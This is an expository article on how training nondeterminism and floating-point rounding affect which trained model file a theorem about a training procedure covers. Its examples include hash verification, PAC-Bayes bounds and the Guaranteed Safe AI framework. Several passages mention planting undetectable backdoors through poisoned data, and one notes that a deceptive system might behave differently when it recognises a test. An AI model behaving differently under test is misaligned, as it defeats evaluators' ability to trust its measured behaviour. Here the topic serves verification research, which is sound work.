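# Training nondeterminism and the question of which trained model a proof covers

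## What a training run computes and why its result is not unique

Training nondeterminism is the tendency of machine-learning programs to produce a different model when rerun with the same code, data and settings. The difference usually starts in the last digit of some sum and grows from there. Most developers don't mind, because the two models score about equally well. It matters much more to anyone who wants to prove something about a model. Mathematicians prove theorems about training procedures, for instance that a procedure limits how far any single training example can shift the result. But a user has one file of numbers, produced by one run on one set of machines. The theorem applies to that file only if the file is an output of the procedure the theorem describes.

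### The training loop

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training sets them. The program starts from random weights and then repeats a short loop. It reads a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Next it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. Finally it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the plainest version the update is

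w_{t+1} = w_t − η g_t

where g_t is the gradient averaged over the batch and η is a small number, the learning rate. Most optimizers (the rules for this last step) also keep running averages of past gradients, so the program carries those along with the weights.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for settling disputes between people who claim to have run the same training job. It represents a run as a chain C_0 → C_1 → … → C_n, where each C_i is a checkpoint containing the weights and the optimizer's running averages after step i, and each arrow is one pass through the training loop. This representation is useful because a step needs nothing from earlier steps except the checkpoint just before it. If two runs start from the same C_0 and end with different checkpoints, there must be a first step at which they diverged.

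Open-1B, a language model that the company Gensyn trained in 2026 and published with its training record, gives a sense of the scale of a training run. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.61 billion weights and that its training took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Most steps used about 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The run produced a file of roughly three gigabytes. A *trained artifact* is one particular file of this kind.

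### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, this loop always produces the same final weights from the same starting weights and batches. But computers store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round whatever does not fit.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this with a toy format that keeps three significant decimal digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit in the format, but their sum, 1253.4, does not, so the machine rounds it to 1250. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. For example, the exact sum of 1000, 4 and 4 is 1008. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000 each time. Adding the small numbers first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

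Real formats have more digits and the same defect. In ordinary Python, where 1e20 means 10²⁰,

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

In double-precision floating point, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing. Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the terms are grouped.

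The size of the effect follows from a standard formula, which Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, use in designing a method for bit-identical training. A single floating-point addition returns

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here u depends on the format. It is 2⁻²⁴ for the common 32-bit format, about six parts in a hundred million, and 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, for bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Open-1B stores its weights. Applying the formula twice to each grouping of a + b + c, and dropping products of two errors, gives the gap between the two totals:

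(a + b)δ₁ − (b + c)δ₃ + (a + b + c)(δ₂ − δ₄)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the errors of adding a and b first, and δ₃ and δ₄ those of adding b and c first. The errors scale with the intermediate sums, which can be far larger than the final one. In the Python example δ₁ is only about −10⁻²¹, and it wipes out the entire answer, because the large terms cancel afterwards. Gradients are sums of positive and negative terms, so cancellation of a milder sort is ordinary in training.

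Thinking Machines also took eight numbers (1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives), shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up each time. The true total is zero, but they got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Training consists largely of such sums. Combining many numbers into one is called *reduction*. In a network as wide as Open-1B, a single output of a layer combines at least 2,048 products, and a gradient combines contributions from every token in the batch. Parallel hardware splits a long reduction into pieces and then merges the partial results, and the mathematical formula does not specify where to split it. The order of operations can affect results on ordinary processors too. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, part of the documentation for a mathematics library that runs on them as well as on GPUs, warns that some routines may return slightly different results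 depending on their internal order of operations.

The same additions in the same order round the same way every time, so rounding alone does not make a program unpredictable. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. Rounding makes the result sensitive to the order of the additions, but something else has to change that order, such as a different number of GPUs or a race between parallel threads.

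### What the recipe declares and what it leaves open

A developer can specify much of a training run in advance with a *recipe*, which consists of the code, the data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size) and the seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) defines a seed as a number that initializes a pseudorandom number generator. The generator is a program that turns the seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) names three places where training typically uses these numbers: the starting weights, the order of the data, and data augmentation, which is the random alteration of training examples. When all three seeds were fixed, the image classifiers in that paper came out the same on every repetition. So a developer can easily control the randomness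 people usually associate with training by recording the seed (42 for Open-1B) in the recipe.

The rest are *execution choices*, which the software and hardware determine while the job runs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) provides one list of them for running a finished model, which is simpler than training. In its experiments, outputs matched bit for bit when four things were the same: the GPU model, the software versions, the number format together with the choice of *kernel* (the program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU), and the number of GPUs that share each layer. The outputs of some models with integer weights still varied because of particular kernels.

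Training adds more sources of variation. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, warns that changing the total number of GPUs, or any of the ways of dividing work among them, can change the numerical results even when everything else is fixed. The same machine may also use different kernels from one run to the next. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used machine-learning library, describes an optional feature that times several algorithms for an operation and keeps the fastest, and notes that timing noise can change which one it picks on the next run.

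The developer partly decides what the recipe includes. Donaghy and colleagues point out that with conventional data-loading software, the order in which examples reach the model changes with the number of parallel workers, so the order is an execution choice. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps every batch identical across GPU counts as long as the data settings stay fixed, which makes the order part of the recipe. Donaghy and colleagues also note that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed unless the recipe also specifies the generator.

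A compact notation for all this is

w = A(D, r, e)

where A is the training procedure (code and hyperparameters), D the data, r the seed, e the execution choices and w the trained artifact. A is a function in the ordinary sense, provided that e really contains everything, down to which thread finished first. Fix D, r and e, and one w follows. But a developer who publishes a recipe publishes A, D and r. That picks out a set of possible artifacts, one for each way the machines might have carried out the work, though some of these may coincide.

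In exact arithmetic, the set would usually have only one member, but e sometimes changes the mathematics itself. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Developers often compute some of these models' rules, such as the limit on how many tokens a subnetwork accepts, separately on each machine. Spreading the job over more machines then changes what the program computes as well as how it rounds.

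Xin also measured how much the members of such a set can differ. Xin trained a small mixture-of-experts model nine times with the same seed, data and hyperparameters, dividing the work differently each time. The final losses lay between 4.576 and 4.610, about the same range as four runs with new seeds. Yet each of the other eight models had the same most likely next token as the reference model only about 69% of the time, compared with 66% for a new seed. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect as changing how the work was divided.

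### Three kinds of sameness

Since e has several parts, "the run gives the same result every time" can mean several things. Rhyner and colleagues distinguish three properties. If the recipe names the software versions, the rest of e can be split into timing, parallelism layout and hardware. The *parallelism layout* is how a run's model and data are split across and within GPUs.

- *Run-to-run determinism*: the same recipe on the same machines and layout gives the same bits every time, so w does not depend on timing.
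- *Layout invariance*: the bits stay the same when the layout changes.
- *Hardware invariance*: the bits stay the same on different kinds of processor.

A training run can repeat exactly on one hardware setup and give a different result on another. When Rhyner and colleagues repeated a training run of an eight-billion-weight model on two GPUs, they got the same result bit for bit. When they used four GPUs and changed nothing else, the model's predictions and loss changed. Likewise, a run may repeat exactly on the same GPU but give a different result on a CPU.

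The properties also apply to single operations. A summation routine in NVIDIA's programming library lets the user choose between no guarantee, the same result on every run on one GPU, and the same result on different GPUs. A whole training run has one of these properties only if every operation that affects the weights has it.

Papers use "deterministic" and "reproducible" inconsistently. Donaghy and colleagues reserve "determinism" for identical results on the same machine and "reproducibility" for identical bits across different hardware. AMD calls a run "reproducible" if the same seed, settings and hardware give the same trajectory, and treats "bitwise-deterministic" as the stricter term. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, rebuilt an open language model on Google's own processors and use "reproduced" to mean that the new model matched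 the original on held-out tests. Matching scores are a fair test of training software but no evidence that the two model files are the same. Models with equal scores can still disagree considerably, as Xin's did.

### Naming a file by its hash

Comparing files of several gigabytes bit by bit is clumsy, especially when their owners are far apart or don't want to hand them over. They can instead compare short strings computed from the files with a cryptographic hash function H. The usual choice, SHA-256, returns 256 bits whatever the size of the file. The same input always gives the same output, and finding two different inputs with the same output should be infeasible. Hashing also takes little computation compared with training. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimizer averages of a model with eight billion weights in about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

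A training run has many checkpoints, and a Merkle tree condenses their hashes into one. Take four files x₁ to x₄, and let ‖ mean joining two strings end to end:

h₁ = H(x₁), h₂ = H(x₂), h₃ = H(x₃), h₄ = H(x₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Someone who has only the root can check a claimed x₃ if the owner sends x₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes x₃ to get h₃, hashes h₃ followed by h₄ to get h₃₄, then hashes h₁₂ followed by h₃₄ and compares the result with the root. Checking one file out of four takes two helper hashes, and with a tree over all 80,957 steps of Open-1B it would take 17. Two people with different roots can also use the tree to find where they disagree, by comparing their values of h₁₂ and h₃₄ and searching only where those differ. Arun and colleagues build such a tree over the individual operations of one training step, so the root fixes every intermediate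 result of the step along with the new weights.

A hash identifies a file's exact bits. Changing the last bit of one weight produces a completely different hash, even though the model answers practically as before, so comparing hashes can't show how similar two models are. Matching hashes show that two people have the same file, but not whether the model in it is accurate or safe, or how it was produced.

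### From the theorem to the file

The theorem is about A and may cover every seed or only most of them. The user has one w and can compute its hash. To apply the theorem, the user needs some reason to believe that w = A(D, r, e), where D is the data the developer declared and the theorem covers the seed r and the execution choices e.

A user could check whether a released model came from its stated recipe by running the recipe again and comparing hashes of the weights. For Open-1B, this would take another month on 48 GPUs. Matching hashes would confirm that the recipe produced the model. The user would learn almost nothing from a mismatch, since it could come from a different order of addition or from a batch of data that the developer never disclosed. Donaghy and colleagues raise this problem for open models whose developers release weights, data and recipe together. A user who follows such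 a recipe faithfully still ends up with slightly different weights, and so cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger in the input sets off. A few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Comparing the models' scores instead of their bits does not help much, because a model with a backdoor can score as well as one without. A broader theorem helps only in part. Even if it holds for every seed and every order of addition, the user must still show that w came from A and D.

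## Stating which models a proof about training covers

The claim "this procedure produces good models" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence before it applies to a particular file. Let G be the set of good models, for example those that misclassify fewer than 5% of new inputs. With w = A(D, r, e) as before, the claim can take five forms.

| Claim | Formula | What ties it to one file w |
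|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A(D, r, e) ∈ G for every r and e | w came out of A run on D, in any way the theorem allows |
| High-probability | Pr over D and r [A(D, r, e) ∈ G] ≥ 1 − d | The same, plus random data, a random seed, no picking among results, and a theorem that covers e |
| Averaged | The average error over models drawn from a distribution Q is at most b | w is a random draw from Q, and even then the bound limits only the average |
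| Bit-exact | w = F(D, r) for one fully specified function F | Evidence that F gives these exact bits, such as a repeated run with the same hash |
| File-level | Check(w) passes, and only good models pass (or bad ones rarely do) | The hash of w and the result of the check |

### Claims about every execution

Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, proved a worst-case claim and then showed by experiment that a real run can easily fall outside it. The perceptron is a simple classifier from the 1950s. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. When it gets a training example wrong, it adds the example to the weights if the right answer was yes and subtracts it if the right answer was no. Training continues until it classifies every example correctly.

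The theorem covers every starting vector and every list of examples that some choice of weights can separate perfectly. Its proof traps the distance the weights have moved between two bounds. After k mistakes,

a k² ≤ ‖w_k − w_0‖² ≤ c k

where a and c are positive numbers that depend on the data and the starting weights. So k is at most c/a, and the mistakes must run out. Murphy and colleagues wrote both the algorithm and the proof in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof).

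Murphy and colleagues then trained perceptrons on 208 sonar readings of rocks and metal cylinders. The Coq version, which calculates with exact fractions, separated the two classes after 275,227 passes through the data. A version in ordinary floating point returned weights that misclassified 2 of the 208 readings. The two programs follow the same algorithm on paper, but the theorem is about exact fractions, so it doesn't cover the floating-point weights. The researchers knew of no convergence proof for the perceptron that allows for rounding errors.

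A worst-case claim therefore has to specify which executions it covers. Computer scientists do this using nondeterministic programs, which leave some choices open, and a relation called refinement. In *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), one specification refines another if the second permits everything the first permits. A recipe that leaves the order of additions open is a nondeterministic program, and a cluster that always adds in one order refines it. If every permitted run of the recipe ends in G, every run on the cluster does too. The floating-point perceptron does not refine the exact one, because it can stop at weights where the exact program would continue.

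Refinement preserves any property that each run has by itself, but it can destroy properties of the whole collection of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties. In their example, a system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it doesn't reveal the secret. A refinement that always outputs the secret bit leaks it.

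Some of the best-known theorems about training are of this collective kind. Differential privacy, for instance, requires that removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of models and every pair D, D′ that differ in one person's data. The formula compares two distributions of results, so nobody can establish it by inspecting one file. It can also fail under refinement. If the order of additions on some cluster depended on the data, the rounding could in principle leak information that the proof assumed the noise would hide.

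### Random seeds and unknown execution choices

Most theorems about learning allow for a small chance of failure, because an unlucky sample of data can mislead any procedure. The probability usually ranges over the data and the seed, which a developer can at least try to draw at random. But execution choices have no known distribution. Thread timing depends on the chip's temperature and on what else is running, and someone chooses the number of GPUs.

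McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, develop a logic for programs that contain both coin flips and open choices. They call the open choices demonic and calculate as if a demon always made the most damaging one. If a program may behave either as P or as P′, its guaranteed probability of success is

min(guarantee of P, guarantee of P′)

One of their examples sets x to −y with some probability between 1/3 and 3/4, and to +y otherwise. If y is positive, x ends up non-negative with a probability of at least 1/4. This bound still holds if the probability of choosing −y itself follows some unmeasured distribution, because the overall chance that x is non-negative is then a weighted average of values that are all at least 1/4. For the same reason, a theorem that holds for the worst execution choices also covers whatever distribution of choices the hardware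 follows.

It also matters what the choices can depend on. Rand and Zdancewic (2016), in *Models for Probabilistic Programs with an Adversary*, give a three-line program. It flips a coin to set x to 0 or 1, leaves y open, and sets z to 1 if x and y differ. If y cannot depend on the coin, z is as random as the coin. If y can depend on it, z may come out as 1 every time, or never. In training, this difference separates a weaker claim from a stronger one:

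weaker: for every e, Pr over r [A(D, r, e) ∈ G] ≥ 1 − d

stronger: Pr over r [A(D, r, e) ∈ G for every e] ≥ 1 − d

Suppose there are 100 equally likely seeds and 100 parallelism layouts, and layout number i produces a bad model only with seed number i. The weaker claim holds with d = 0.01. But every seed produces a bad model under one of the layouts, so the probability in the stronger claim is zero.

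The weaker claim is enough if nothing about the execution depends on the seed, but that is hard to be sure of. The seed sets the order of the data, which may affect which threads finish first. A developer who sees a run going badly may restart it on a different number of GPUs. And anyone who has the seed can work out every later pseudorandom draw before training starts. Rand and Zdancewic consider four degrees of knowledge an adversary might have. Knowing the draws in advance is the highest, which they compare to a compromised system, and only the stronger claim holds up against an adversary with that knowledge.

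One way to prove the stronger claim is to prove something about every model that the file format can hold. Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, did this in Coq. Write R(w) for the error rate of w on new inputs and R̂(w) for its error rate on m training examples. For a model that somebody fixed before seeing the data, the probability that R(w) exceeds R̂(w) by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). A file of b bits can hold at most 2^b different models. Adding up their failure probabilities (the union bound) gives

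Pr over D [some w has R(w) > R̂(w) + ε] ≤ 2^b · exp(−2mε²)

This guarantee covers every seed and execution choice at once, provided the training data are a truly random sample. Bagnall and Stewart could therefore train their networks in TensorFlow, an ordinary machine-learning library, without assuming anything about how it works.

The drawback is that ε grows with the size of the file. The experiments used 240,000 images of handwritten digits and a failure probability of one in a billion. A small network with 2-bit weights, totaling 15,944 bits, had ε = 0.152. The 16-bit version has 127,104 bits and had ε = 0.429, so although it was 95.8% accurate on the training data, its guaranteed accuracy on new images was only 53%. Open-1B has about 26 billion bits, so an ε of 0.05 would require about 3.6 trillion independent examples. That is roughly ten times the number of tokens in its training run,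 and tokens from the same document are not independent.

A smaller set of models would give a better bound. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets*, a 2024 paper, develops bounds that hold for every model in a set that may depend on the training data. The models that training can produce from one seed, across all execution choices, form such a set, but using these bounds would first require working out how complex the set is.

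Researchers have machine-checked a fair amount of this theory. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), for example, proves a bound based on how well a class of models can fit random labels. A machine-checked proof leaves little doubt about the derivation, but someone still has to show that a particular model file and its training data meet the assumptions.

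### When every file is a possible output

Some recipes add random noise on purpose, often for privacy:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η g_t + σ ξ_t

Here ξ_t is a fresh vector of Gaussian random numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. Gaussian noise can take any value, although large values are very unlikely. Now pick any file w*, including one with a backdoor. If the noise in the last step happens to be

ξ_t = (w* − w_t + η g_t) / σ

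the run ends exactly at w*. So every weight vector is a possible output of the recipe, and "this file is a possible output" is true of all files and rules out none. A worst-case claim about such a procedure could hold only if every model were good. Useful theorems about noisy training are therefore about probabilities, and to apply one a user needs evidence of how the developer drew the noise.

The claim rules out more models if the developer declares a seed. A 64-bit seed can generate at most 2⁶⁴ sequences of noise, while the weights of Open-1B could take about 2 to the power of 26 billion values. With the data and the execution choices fixed, training could therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible weight files. But if the developer may supply the noise as a list of numbers, as they might when using a hardware random-number generator, they could have worked backwards from w*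 to get the list.

### Averages and single draws

PAC-Bayes theory proves averaged claims. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) It works with two distributions over models: a prior P, which has to be chosen without looking at the training data, and a posterior Q, which may depend on them. A typical posterior is a Gaussian cloud around the trained weights. In a form due to McAllester, which Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, restate, the following holds with probability at least 1 − d over the data, for every Q at once:

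avg R(w) ≤ avg R̂(w) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m / d)) / 2m ]

Both averages are over w drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) and measures how far the data have moved the posterior Q from the prior P. With 50,000 training examples, a KL of 500 and d = 0.05, the square root is about 7 percentage points.

The bound holds for every Q, so it applies whichever execution choices led to Q. But it limits only the average error of models drawn from Q. That average can be 2% even if one model in ten is wrong 20% of the time, and the user may have one of those models.

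"Disintegrated" bounds apply to a single draw. They hold with probability at least 1 − d over the data and over one model w drawn from the posterior Q_D, where Q_D is the distribution that a fixed algorithm computes from the data D. Viallard and colleagues compare two. The older one is by Rivasplata and colleagues (2020). Put in the same form as the bound above, it reads

R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + √[ (ln(Q_D(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√m / d)) / 2m ]

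The only change on the right-hand side is that the values at the drawn model replace the averages over all models. This suits someone who holds one file, because they can compute the log ratio from it once they know Q_D and P. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) counts this as a clear advantage, but notes that the ratio can vary a lot from draw to draw. This variation makes the ratio awkward to minimise during training.

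Viallard and colleagues' own bound uses a Rényi divergence, which is related to KL and depends on the two distributions as a whole, so it is the same for every draw. They expected this bound to be looser in theory, but it was more stable to optimise and gave better results in their experiments. Covering a single model can loosen the bound only slightly. In one version, with 5,000 examples and d = 0.05, it adds about 0.002 to a limit on the divergence between R̂(w) and R(w).

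Both bounds assume a deterministic algorithm that turns the data into Q_D, and a run whose rounding varies between executions doesn't meet that assumption. The guarantee still holds if the final draw of w uses fresh randomness and comes after all the execution choices. Those choices may depend on the data or on chance, but once made, they define one rule for turning data into a posterior, and the theorem holds for every such rule. The guarantee fails if someone looks at the drawn w and then reruns the job.

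These bounds suit models whose developers designed training to end with a random draw from a known distribution. An ordinary training run has no such draw. Its weights vary with the seed, but nobody has a formula for the probability of getting a particular weights file, so there is no value for Q_D(w) to put into the bound.

### Keeping the best of twenty seeds

Suppose a theorem promises a good model with d = 0.05, and a developer trains with 20 different seeds and keeps the model with the best score. The union bound limits the probability that at least one of the 20 is bad to

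20 × 0.05 = 1

which guarantees nothing. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether the developer then keeps a bad model depends on how they choose. Choosing by accuracy on the training data favours models that have memorised those data, which is the very failure that bounds on R(w) − R̂(w) are supposed to limit. And a developer who wants a bad model, when each seed independently has a 5% chance of giving one, needs 20 attempts on average.

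Readers can still use the theorem if they know the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, each run needs d = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. In many bounds this makes very little difference, because d appears only inside a logarithm. In the PAC-Bayes example above, allowing for 20 draws raises the square root from 7.14 to 7.16 points, and allowing for a million raises it to 7.23. The problem is unreported attempts, which are especially easy to make with disintegrated bounds, because another draw from the posterior means adding new noise to finished weights and takes seconds instead of weeks.

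A developer who publishes a commitment to one seed before training can't search over seeds afterwards, but can still search over execution choices, such as how the work is divided. In Xin's experiments, dividing the work differently changed the model about as much as using a new seed did. Trying 20 ways of dividing the work would therefore give the developer nearly as much choice of model as trying 20 seeds, and the recipe would look the same each time.

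### One exact function

Making training bit-exact closes this loophole. If the recipe fixes every operation and its order, the execution details e are no longer free, and the trained weights are w = F(D, r), determined by the data D and the seed r. A high-probability theorem then has to hold only for that one way of executing the training. The seed must still be drawn at random. D must also be the data the theorem assumes, because bit-exact training on poisoned examples can perfectly reproduce a backdoored model.

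F also includes its own rounding. A theorem about training with real numbers applies to F only if the theorem allows for rounding error or F makes none. Murphy and colleagues avoided rounding in their perceptron by calculating with exact fractions. Coq translated their verified program into Haskell, and the result took 95.4 hours on the sonar data, compared with 49 seconds for the floating-point program. Replacing Coq's fractions and lists with Haskell's own reduced the time to 2.14 hours, but relying on the theorem then means trusting that Haskell's versions behave the same way.

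### Checking the file itself

Murphy and colleagues also built a checker, which takes weights from any source and tests them on every training example. They proved in Coq that any weights it accepts separate the data. If it rejects the weights, it returns the examples they misclassify. On the sonar data the check took 0.3 seconds, and training in floating point and then checking took under a minute in total. But the theorem about training no longer applies with this approach, so the floating-point program might never finish, or might keep producing weights that fail the check, as it did here.

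Error on new inputs is harder to check, because nobody can list all the inputs. But a user can test the file on a random sample. Let n be the number of test examples and R_test(w) the error rate on them. Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[R(w) > R_test(w) + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05:

ε = √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012

If the file gets 3% of the test examples wrong, its true error rate is at most about 4.2%, at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of weights, the seed, the layout or the developer's honesty. In Bagnall and Stewart's experiment, 40,000 test images gave ε = 0.016 for both networks, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance that the bound fails. Using only the training data, they had got ε = 0.152 and 0.429.

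Choosing among models also raises ε only slightly here. If the developer runs the same test on 20 candidate files and keeps the best, the union bound gives an ε of √(ln 400 / 20,000), or 0.017.

The test examples must be independent of w, and this is the only part of the file's history that still matters. The formula no longer applies if the developer trained on the examples or repeatedly adjusted the model after seeing its test scores. A simple safeguard is to publish the hash of w before drawing the examples. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use.

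*Bound to Disagree* (2026) offers a method that needs no labels on the new examples. It trains a second, surrogate model of a kind for which good bounds exist, and measures how often the two models disagree on unlabelled inputs. In the simplest case, whenever w is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

R(w) ≤ R(surrogate) + Pr[w and the surrogate disagree]

The method doesn't change the original model or its training. But the result is useful only if the surrogate is itself accurate and agrees with w most of the time.

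### Regret bounds and guaranteed safe AI

Two research programmes on AI safety that aim for mathematical guarantees have settled on different objects to prove things about. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks guarantees for agents that learn while they act, often in the form of regret bounds. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not knowing its environment in advance. For an agent π acting for T steps in an environment μ,

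Regret(π, μ, T) = (best expected reward possible in μ) − (expected reward of π in μ)

and a regret bound limits this for every μ in some class. It is a claim about a procedure, worst-case over environments and averaged over chance events. It doesn't transfer easily to a file of weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of at most √T over a million steps allows a total loss of 1,000, and the agent could incur all of it in the last 1,000 steps. Somebody who froze the agent at that point would have a bad model from a procedure with a good bound.

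Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesianism, describes uncertainty with sets of probability distributions and evaluates an agent by the worst member of the set, much as McIver and Morgan do with demonic choice. In an online post on learning theory, Pathak defines regret for such sets and tentatively suggests that it may be what Kosoy means by "infra-Bayes-regret". This regret reduces to the usual regret if the set contains every distribution, and to Bayesian regret, an average over one prior, if the set contains only that prior. Pathak also calls it extremely unrealistic, given how complex the world is, to assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Sets of distributions are a way to relax that assumption. However, they describe the agent's surroundings, so a regret bound based on them covers rounding and thread timing inside the agent only if the theorem models those too.

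Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for a proof about the finished system. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The framework explicitly makes no assumptions about how the AI was produced. Most of what it requires is therefore file-level, although the proof usually also covers the surrounding software and hardware.

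The proof may even cover only the model's output. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. A proof that each translated program does the same as the original would be enough, whatever the translator's weights. They also allow for weaker guarantees, including a proof that a system will converge towards safe behaviour with more data or computation, which is a claim about a procedure. Their world models can also leave choices open. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict, for example, the model may list possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for each.

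### Proving things about the procedure or about the file

The main advantage of checking only the file is that the user has to trust very little. The check is valid even if the developer's software has bugs, the GPUs add numbers in an arbitrary order and the log of the run is missing. It also currently gives much tighter bounds. For large networks, theorems that start from the training data alone often give an upper bound on the error rate above 100%, while testing on 10,000 fresh examples determines the rate to within about one percentage point.

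But checking a file can establish only some properties. It can't establish privacy, which depends on what would have happened with different data, and it can't rule out rare failures. Even if the model makes no mistakes on 10,000 random examples, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in ordinary data adds nothing to R(w), so a larger sample of ordinary data would not reveal it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They also argue that testing always assumes some similarity between test inputs and real ones, and that a deceptive system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

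A proof about all inputs would solve this. They acknowledge that such proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, but expect AI to make them much easier to produce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the more modest option of seeking guarantees for only some modules of a system. Another option is to distil part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify.

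A proof about a training procedure covers every model the procedure will ever produce. It can establish properties that no single model file has, such as privacy, and it applies before anyone has spent money on training. Its weakness is that someone must establish the link between the theorem and the file again for each model, and that link fails if the arithmetic, the data or the selection of the run differs from what the theorem assumes.

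The two approaches can be used together. A user can bound a released model's ordinary error rate with a fresh test set, regardless of how the model was trained. To argue that nobody planted a backdoor, the user would inspect the declared data and code, which helps only if they produced the released model.

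## Where two runs of the same recipe part ways

When a user repeats a declared run, the hash can change for several reasons other than dishonesty. Some causes can act on every repeat, while others act only when the parallelism layout or the hardware changes. Most affect only the rounding. A few change the order of the training examples or the random draws, and these matter more to a theorem that makes assumptions about the order or the draws.

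### The same eight numbers, added three ways

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add

101, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, −100

The exact total is 3. Adding from left to right loses every small number, because 101 + 0.4 is 101.4, which rounds back to 101, and the same thing happens five more times. The last step gives 101 − 100 = 1.

Parallel hardware adds in pairs and then adds the results, which makes a tree. Pairing neighbours gives 2.9:

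101 + 0.4 → 101; 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7; 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6; 0.3 − 100 = −99.7

101 + 0.7 → 102; 0.6 − 99.7 = −99.1

102 − 99.1 = 2.9

Pairing each number with the one four places further on, and then combining results two places apart, gives 3.2:

101 + 0.2 → 101; 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8; 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6; 0.4 − 100 = −99.6

101 + 0.6 → 102; 0.8 − 99.6 = −98.8

102 − 98.8 = 3.2

Real kernels use both kinds of tree. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU adds up a long list. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, the threads of a group (32 on NVIDIA chips) combine their totals, and then the groups combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, or how many numbers each one holds, can therefore change the tree. Triton, a common language for writing kernels, pairs distant threads first by default. Yang and colleagues added a mode that pairs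 neighbours first.

### Inside one GPU

An *atomic addition* lets many threads add to the same number in memory without overwriting each other. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in which order. The order depends on timing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists factors that affect this timing, including which threads are waiting for memory, what the caches contain and the clock speed. Atomic additions can therefore give different bits when a run is repeated on the same machine with the same settings.

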